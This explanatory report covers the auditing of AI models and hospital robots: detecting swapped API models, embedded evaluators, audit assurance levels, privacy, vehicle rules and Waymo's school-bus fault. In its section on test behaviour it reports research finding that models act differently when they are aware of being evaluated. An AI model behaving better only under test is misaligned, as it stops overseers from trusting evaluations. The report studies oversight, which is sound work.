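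If two January answers match at 30 positions on average, two June answers also match at 30, and a January answer matches a June answer at only 24, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If nothing had changed, the distance should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two months shows how large a distance chance can produce.

In simulations with 25 requests and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it caught a typical change about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that deviated from those of the models Meta had released. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, one or two false alarms would be expected. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show why a service deviated. The company may have compressed the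 model to save money, or set it up wrongly.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test was usually little more likely to flag a compressed copy of a small model than an unchanged model. The same model could also look different when two companies ran it with different software.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper and more sensitive signal. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services report the highest of these probabilities. They sent only the letter "x", asked for a one-token reply, and compared the average logarithms of the reported probabilities over time. They did this every hour for more than four months with 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models, and found 37 suspected changes. The rate was 0.86 a year per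 endpoint, ranging from none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 at those of another provider, Fireworks. At the prices of one OpenAI model, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on a large gateway reported the token probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without these probabilities by finding requests for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model alters its answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and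 Identity* (2026) uses a sequential test related to the betting tests for injury rates, which lets the auditor keep checking without accumulating false alarms.

Some resellers may never have supplied the model they advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models and directly audited 24 endpoints from three of those services. Some endpoints gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised.

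In October, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that such a check now needs little. They asked models to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Even when asked to choose at random, models pick some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the replies with a stored set from a trusted source. The researchers tried it on 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For four advertised models that they studied more closely, the verdict was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. But for some models, a small change of settings set off an alarm, and the test can't show whether the model or something around it has changed.

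Qin and colleagues, who propose defining a robot by its permissions, gave a 24-question governance test to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, leading models from OpenAI and Google. Both got full marks with identical answers, so the test could not have detected a switch from one to the other. A question with a clear right answer can't distinguish two models that both know it. Miao and colleagues had much more success because they asked models to pick a colour, which has no right answer and so exposes each model's habits.

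A change in favourite colours would suggest that the hospital's supplier had switched models, but it wouldn't show whether the new one was safe. Identical answers to the 24 governance questions would be mildly reassuring about those 24 situations, but a new model could still handle a wheelchair in a doorway differently. The hospital would probably do best to run the colour test every day and repeat the corridor tests when the answers change.

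All of these methods also assume that the supplier treats the auditor's requests like any others. Qin and colleagues conclude that cryptographic or hardware evidence is necessary when a supplier might adapt to the tests. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes comparing overall patterns from checking individual answers, which requires the supplier and auditor to share the random seed that the model used. A mathematical proof can also show which model produced an answer, but one such method takes several minutes for a medium-sized model, according to Chauvin and colleagues, and a robot approaching a patient can't wait that long.

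### Better behaviour during a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars polluted far more on the road. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

People wrote Volkswagen's software to recognise tests, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, the group's joint work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. This makes better test results hard to interpret. If a new version of a model does less harm in a safety test than the old one, but also writes more often that it is being tested, part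 of the improvement may not carry over outside tests.

Much less is known about robots. Volkswagen's cars are the clearest case of a machine that behaved differently under test, but they weren't robots. No one yet knows whether a robot controlled by a language model would recognise a safety test and behave differently because of it. A robot could also do better in tests without recognising them, for example because a dummy is easier to detect than a patient in a dark dressing gown.

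The hospital can use the remedy from the Volkswagen case and measure the robots during ordinary work. An auditor might use a separate sensor to record how closely the robots pass dummies in an announced test and people in the same corridor a week later. Suppose the average distance is 0.9 metres in the test and 0.7 in service. With 50 passes in each setting and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, chance would almost never produce such a gap. But people also walk towards robots, which dummies don't, so the gap alone wouldn't show that the robots had recognised the test. The auditor could narrow the possibilities by repeating the test unannounced, with actors instead of dummies. The most dangerous situations, such as a person falling in front of a moving robot, will still need dummies because actors can't perform them safely.

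### How much deception an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits of leading AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor accepts without checking. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the auditor queries one system and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
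| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to the systems' workings | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Highly sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
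| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor would test a few of the robots and mostly accept the manufacturer's account of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and confirm that the robots on the wards run the software it examined. At AAL-3, the auditor could follow every update as it happened and look into anything that seemed odd. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the manufacturer might be cheating and would take some of the robots apart.

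The January 2026 proposal described AAL-1 as achievable, AAL-2 as possible by the middle of that year with enough investment, AAL-3 as at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. It therefore recommended AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so an audit at that level could well have missed Volkswagen's software. A modest road test exposed that software, which shows that an independent measurement of the right thing can sometimes reveal more than months of reading internal documents.

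The estimates are for AI companies, and an audit of delivery robots might cost much less. But at those prices, an AAL-1 audit would cost the hospital $1,500 to $3,000 for each of its 200 robots if it paid alone. If the manufacturer had 50 similar customers, one audit of its shared software and procedures would cost $30 to $60 per robot, though each hospital would still need someone to inspect its own corridors.

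### Insiders and outsiders

The people who know most about a system are usually the least independent. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company's own auditors typically see the whole system, hired outside auditors see part of it, and researchers and users see only what it does. An auditor who works at the manufacturer every day would hear about failed tests and abandoned fixes that the hospital never hears about. But as accountants found with continuous auditing, an auditor who is always there can become part of the operation.

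AI companies began a large experiment with this arrangement in late 2026. Apollo Research had argued for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release, although the company may have used it internally long before. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. Apollo added that models may recognise tests, so evidence from their ordinary work is more valuable.

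In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit group that tests advanced AI models, had a team inside the company with much the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and a place to work. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions.

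Those redactions were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the cases it noted, that report had no redactions important to its conclusions.

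OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangements also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

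OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If they do, Apollo's right to explain them will matter a great deal, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive result for a good one.

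Some critics object to the whole approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

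The point about authority seems the hardest to answer. Disclosure and rules about who may work on which audit can reduce the effect of friendships, and METR's frankness about the redactions suggests it is willing to embarrass its host. But an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid some disputes with it, even if the evaluator never changes a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would pay them.

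The hospital could apply some of this cheaply. It could choose the auditor itself, share the cost with the manufacturer's other customers, and insist on a contract that lets the auditor report every refusal and redaction. It would still want an outsider on the wards, because nobody at the manufacturer's office is likely to hear about a visitor who steps back from a robot and falls.

### Cameras in homes and wards

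An auditor of a chatbot can read conversations, some of them very private. An auditor of robots may also see people being washed or a family quarrelling in its kitchen. Many of these people, such as visitors and children, never agreed to use the robot.

Collecting less data would protect privacy, but it can also remove evidence the auditor needs. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive parts of a log, limiting who can read them, and keeping only what an investigation needs. A household robot could also analyse its video itself and send the auditor only counts of contacts and hard stops. The auditor would then depend on the robot's analysis, and any fall the robot failed to detect would go uncounted. Blurring faces would similarly hide whether a patient looked frightened. A reasonable compromise might be to store video briefly in the home or hospital and let an auditor view it there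 after an accident, with the permission of the people in it.

Deletion can also conflict with the audit record. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a video, removing it from a hash chain would look like tampering. The robots can avoid this by storing the video elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, which lets the hospital delete the video without breaking the chain. Qin and colleagues add that the deletion should itself be a signed entry showing who removed what kind of record and when. The auditor still can't recover the contents, so the hospital needs a rule against erasing evidence during an accident investigation.

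Staff have different worries, because the robots' logs show where nurses were, how quickly they responded and who pressed the emergency stop. If a manager used these records to identify who was "holding up deliveries", nurses would soon hesitate to press the button, and the hospital would lose both a safeguard and a source of evidence. The hospital could replace names with codes and forbid the use of audit data in disciplinary cases. But codes offer little protection on a ward with one nurse at night, because anyone with the roster can identify that nurse.

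Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues point out in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that several sets of rules may apply at once. A robot in assisted living might have to follow both its city's privacy requirements and health regulations. An auditor who checks the same model of robot in two cities may therefore receive different data from each.

### Who holds the data

Even with everyone's permission, no single organisation has the full record. The hospital's robots might involve four.

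| Organisation | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Sensor logs, software versions, complaints from other hospitals |
| Model supplier | The date and nature of changes to the rented model |
| Integrator, the firm that installed the robots | Maps, speed settings, connections to lifts and doors |
| Hospital | Accident book, staff rosters, corridor cameras |

Suppose a hospital robot leaves a lift and hits a visitor. The manufacturer's log shows that the lift sent an "all clear" signal. Only the integrator knows what that signal was supposed to mean, and only the hospital's camera shows where the visitor was standing. Each organisation could truthfully report that its own part worked. The manufacturer may refuse to release its logs because of trade secrets or a possible lawsuit, and the integrator's contract may have ended two years ago.

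Some laws give authorities a right to such records, but the hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys the robots. The contract can state which records each company must keep, for how long, and how soon it must give them to an auditor. It should also require a common format and synchronised clocks. The model supplier's records are likely to be the hardest to get, because the supplier may have no contract with the hospital.

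Hospitals would learn more if they could also see one another's accidents. Falco and colleagues propose compulsory public release of anonymised data from the recorders in automated systems. This would go further than aviation, where airlines report individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only an analysis of the combined data. Anonymity is harder on a hospital ward than on an aircraft with 200 passengers. If a report mentions a delivery robot, a dementia ward and a broken hip in March, neighbours may recognise the patient. Publishing the cause, the software version and the type of corridor, without the place or date, would protect the patient better and still help other hospitals know what to look for.

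## What does the law require, and what have regular audits achieved?

Self-driving cars are subject to more detailed safety rules than almost any other robot the public meets, so they are the best guide to what a legal duty to keep checking a robot might look like. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two closely related sets of rules for them. UN Regulation 185 suits countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, such as those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

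Neither applies to the hospital's delivery robots. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. The hospital could still copy much of the regulation into a contract.

### What a carmaker has to show

Both sets of rules require manufacturers to have a safety case and a *safety management system*, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers from the first design until the last car is retired. After release, manufacturers must also carry out *in-service monitoring and reporting*, which means tracking how their cars drive and telling the authority about specified events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global rules, adds that the safety management system includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. Every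 car also needs a recorder for safety-related data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The rules contain few numerical requirements. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. Auditors therefore spend much of their time judging procedures and arguments.

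The draft did include some absolute requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the global rules but objected that no driving system could meet that requirement. The objection is reasonable, for the same reason that a limit of zero harmful contacts doesn't suit the hospital's fleet.

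The draft also required a car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The carmakers and Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigns for buyers, disagree about much else in the draft, but both complained that nobody had said how to measure this.

One requirement that an auditor could check in detail is that the manufacturer test a wide enough range of situations. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring tests to give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the approved operating conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it would benefit from a strict reading. The manufacturer proposes its own measure of coverage and its own target, and has to defend them.

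Suppose the robots' manufacturer lists five kinds of corridor, four kinds of person and three kinds of floor, which makes 60 combinations. If it has tested all but the 15 that involve children, its coverage is 75 per cent, but the same tests would give 100 per cent if it left children off the list. The auditor should therefore examine the list before the percentage.

### Who checks, and how often

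The carmakers' comments help identify gaps in the draft global rules, because companies look closely at what they may have to pay for. The Alliance pointed out that the draft didn't state how often to audit the safety management system, what qualifications auditors need, or whether one country would accept another's audit. For comparison, a manufacturer's certificate under UN Regulation 156, on software updates, lasts up to three years, during which the delivery robots would have about 36 updates.

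The draft also left open whether the independent reviewer of a safety case must come from outside the company. The Alliance wanted to allow internal reviewers from a separate department, partly because outsiders would need access to trade secrets. Consumer Reports worried that a safety case without independent assessment would become a "documentation exercise". That worry is more serious in the United States than in Europe, because no American authority has to approve the car before it goes on sale.

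Some requirements may also escape assessment. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper that, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, found requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The forum's experts have since produced a guidance document and plan further amendments.

Two proposals from October would change what the auditor examines. The Netherlands suggested a management system for AI, covering such things as training data, testing and changes to models. This would save a lot of work because each model update would not need a new approval. But a manufacturer with excellent procedures could still release an update like the hospital's June one, which recognised most people sooner but wheelchair users later, so somebody would still have to test the model.

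Britain's transport officials also considered approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. One audit could then serve several carmakers. The paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The hospital would have the same problems with a rented model.

### Which events count

According to Consumer Reports, the draft had three levels of reporting: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance objected to the thresholds. One was whether anybody needed medical attention, which the Alliance said could be met by someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another was whether the car was towed, although a light bump that breaks a sensor can make a self-driving car undrivable.

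These objections are reasonable, but the thresholds can also miss dangerous events. If a self-driving car can't continue, it is supposed to bring itself to a stop that reduces the risk, and the manufacturer has to report a failure to do so. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, noted that the text doesn't require a report when the car stops in an unsafe place. Under a similar rule, no report would be required if a delivery robot shut down across the doors of the emergency lift.

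The European Commission has proposed using warning signs as well as crashes. Its October paper tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better of the two results it highlighted was for the distance to the vehicle ahead. By that measure, a randomly chosen crash would look riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting which fleet will have more crashes next year.

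### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

Countries have to put the global rules into their own law. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may influence American regulators and manufacturers.

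### Robots that count as machinery in Europe

The law normally treats a delivery robot in a European hospital as machinery, and this classification matters more than it used to. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the closest thing to a general duty of continuous monitoring, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, normally 15 days after the provider learns of one, or 10 days after a death.

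Two lists of product laws in an annex to the Act determine whether these articles apply to a robot. If AI is a safety component in a product covered by the first list, and the product needs an outside assessment, all the Act's high-risk duties apply. For products covered by the second list, which include cars and aircraft, Article 2 removes nearly all those duties and leaves the matter to the laws for those products.

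Machinery was originally on the first list. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, reportedly moved it to the second and postponed the duties to August 2028 for products still on the first. If so, Article 72 doesn't apply to a robot that would be high-risk only because it is machinery, and won't in 2028 either. The Commission can reportedly add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

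This changes the legal basis of some of the research on auditing robots. Lucaj and colleagues, for example, followed the original AI Act when they included monitoring after release among the legal duties they turned into audit criteria for robots in ventilation ducts. The criteria may still be good, but a manufacturer can no longer assume that Article 72 requires it to meet them. An auditor who cites the article in a report on an ordinary delivery robot is probably citing the wrong law.

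A robot can still come under Article 72 for other reasons. If it is also a medical device, it probably remains on the first list. If it infers patients' emotions from their faces, the Act treats that function as high-risk in any machine, and the duties are due to apply from December 2027. A care robot such as GARMI, whose camera module recorded facial expressions, might therefore need Article 72 monitoring even though a lunch-delivery robot doesn't.

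The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It has requirements of its own for records and for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn:

| Subject | What the Machinery Regulation requires | What it would mean for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software | A log of interventions and of the versions installed after sale, available for five years after each upload | A history of about 60 monthly updates |
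| Safety decisions by software | Recorded data on how the safety system reached its decisions, kept for one year | Evidence of why robot 114 did or didn't brake |
| Self-changing behaviour | The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot may learn a better route, but may not teach itself to push doors open |
| Correction | People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | The manufacturer can't release a robot whose learning nobody can reverse |

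Before sale, an outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers and assessors could easily disagree about what that means. The term clearly fits a robot that keeps learning on the ward, but it may not fit a model that the manufacturer trains in advance and then freezes.

These rules would give an auditor much better evidence than many robots now produce, but they don't require anyone to examine it regularly. The manufacturer has to keep the decision records so that it can show the machine complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The hospital's own auditor has no right to request them. A manufacturer must test samples of its products on the market and keep a register of complaints when the risks make this appropriate, which leaves it a lot of discretion. So the hospital would still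 need to put access to the logs and the dates of audits in its contract.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

The United States has no federal requirement for regular audits of self-driving cars. It relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out which crashes companies have to report if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash.

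| What happened with a self-driving car | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five calendar days of the company learning of it |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car did the hitting | By the 15th of the following month |
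| A near miss | No report |

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving self-driving cars and about 3,700 involving cars with driver assistance. It estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare. All the reporting would take 110 companies about 19,200 hours a year, or 175 hours each on average, which is modest for a company that operates cars on public roads.

Commenters asked for more data, but NHTSA declined to collect mileage because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. This makes sense for faults that one alarming crash can reveal, but it leaves researchers such as those at IIHS without the mileage they need to compare most companies' crash rates. NHTSA can ask for mileage in an investigation, but only after it decides which company to investigate.

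NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of the reports, arguing that it would delay the warning. Companies have to report a crash when they hear an allegation, before anyone has confirmed it. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and can investigate further. Not requiring verification seems the right choice for an early warning, since the time lost to a false report matters less than the risk that a late one lets the same fault injure somebody else.

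A bigger weakness is that the definition of a crash requires a physical impact between a vehicle and a road user or property. A pedestrian who fell while jumping back from a self-driving car might therefore be missing from the reports, like the elderly visitor in the hospital.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, generally within five working days, and provide a free remedy, whether or not the defect has caused a crash. The remedy can be a software update sent over the air, so a recalled car may never visit a garage, and the company may have installed the update before it announces the recall. NHTSA doesn't test or approve the update before the company releases it. The agency publishes recalls separately from crash reports.

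More American guidance is coming, but it will be voluntary. In July NHTSA began asking for comments on possible chapters about safety management, safety cases and continuous safety monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing the news coverage.

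The most useful evidence came from Austin, where the school district had cameras on its buses to catch drivers passing illegally. In a letter dated 20 November, the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. It said five of the 19 happened in November, after Waymo told it that a software update had dealt with the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo continued to operate.

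Waymo finished installing a fix across its fleet on 17 November. On 5 December it announced that it would file a voluntary recall covering 3,067 cars. It said nobody had been injured.

The district's cameras kept recording illegal passes after that. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, opened its own investigation. According to its preliminary report, a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. An update to help the car recognise buses would not have prevented this, because the car relied on the worker's answer.

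A member of the public and a school district exposed the fault. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's own monitoring had already detected it. Federal crash reporting could not have revealed it, because none of the 19 traffic offences involved a collision.

In November 2025 Waymo announced that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Even an accurate audit of this kind may not reveal that a worker will misread a particular bus.

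Waymo and the district could also have used the district's figures as a simple test of the fix. Nineteen passes in a little over 13 weeks is about 1.4 a week. At that rate, if the passes were independent, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going a little more than two school weeks without one. They could have agreed in advance not to describe the problem as fixed until two weeks had passed without a violation, and to keep the cars away from school bus stops in the meantime. Any new violation would have shown immediately that the fix was incomplete, though two clean weeks would not have proved that the rate was zero.

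The bus cameras provided a record that didn't depend on Waymo or its cars' sensors, and the hospital's own camera at the busiest lift could do the same for the delivery robots.

### New York's yearly audits of hiring software

New York City's regulation of hiring software has provided an unusually direct test of compulsory audits at fixed intervals. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

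The auditor mainly calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.75 has complied and may keep using the tool, although the figure could help a rejected candidate who sues under other discrimination laws.

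In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

Many of the employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, so that figure isn't a compliance rate. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can override a human decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters don't give the score that much weight, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it decided. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

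The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, three quarters of those didn't reach the right department. Few applicants would have called anyway, since rejected applicants usually can't tell that software ranked the applications.

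The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors hadn't proved all of them, but even if half turned out to be compliant, the department would have missed most of the violations in companies it had chosen to examine.

A yearly audit can go out of date as soon as the supplier updates its tool, but we can't tell from New York's record how much damage that does, because the system failed at an earlier stage. Employers could decide for themselves that they were exempt, and the city seldom checked. Daily audits would have had the same problem. For the hospital, this is a reason to write down exactly which robots the audit covers and to have someone other than the manufacturer confirm the list.

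### Have audits reduced harm?

New York's audits may have persuaded some suppliers to improve their tools, and publicity about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses probably made the company act sooner. But neither case has a comparison group, so we can't tell how many people New York's law protected or how many illegal passes would have happened without the Waymo investigation. No study appears to have measured whether regular audits of robots or other AI systems reduce injuries or other harm.

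Research on other kinds of inspection is more encouraging. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare 409 of them with 409 similar businesses it hadn't inspected. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, they report that the inspected businesses had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. However, the inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, which the hospital's auditor could do only if a contract allowed it.

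How auditors are chosen and paid also matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The comparison plants were also audited, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives. This is the best evidence here that an audit can prevent harm as well as detect it.

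A robot manufacturer could run a similar experiment. Suppose it supplied 50 hospitals like the one in the example, gave 25 of them monthly independent audits, and left the other 25 with a yearly one. At the usual rate, each group would have about 900 harmful contacts a year. If monthly audits reduced contacts by 10 per cent, about the size of the effect in California, the experiment would have a little more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference after one year and nearly a 90 per cent chance after two. These chances would be lower if some hospitals were much more dangerous than others. Someone would also have to count contacts the same way at every hospital, because those with more audits would probably notice more of them.
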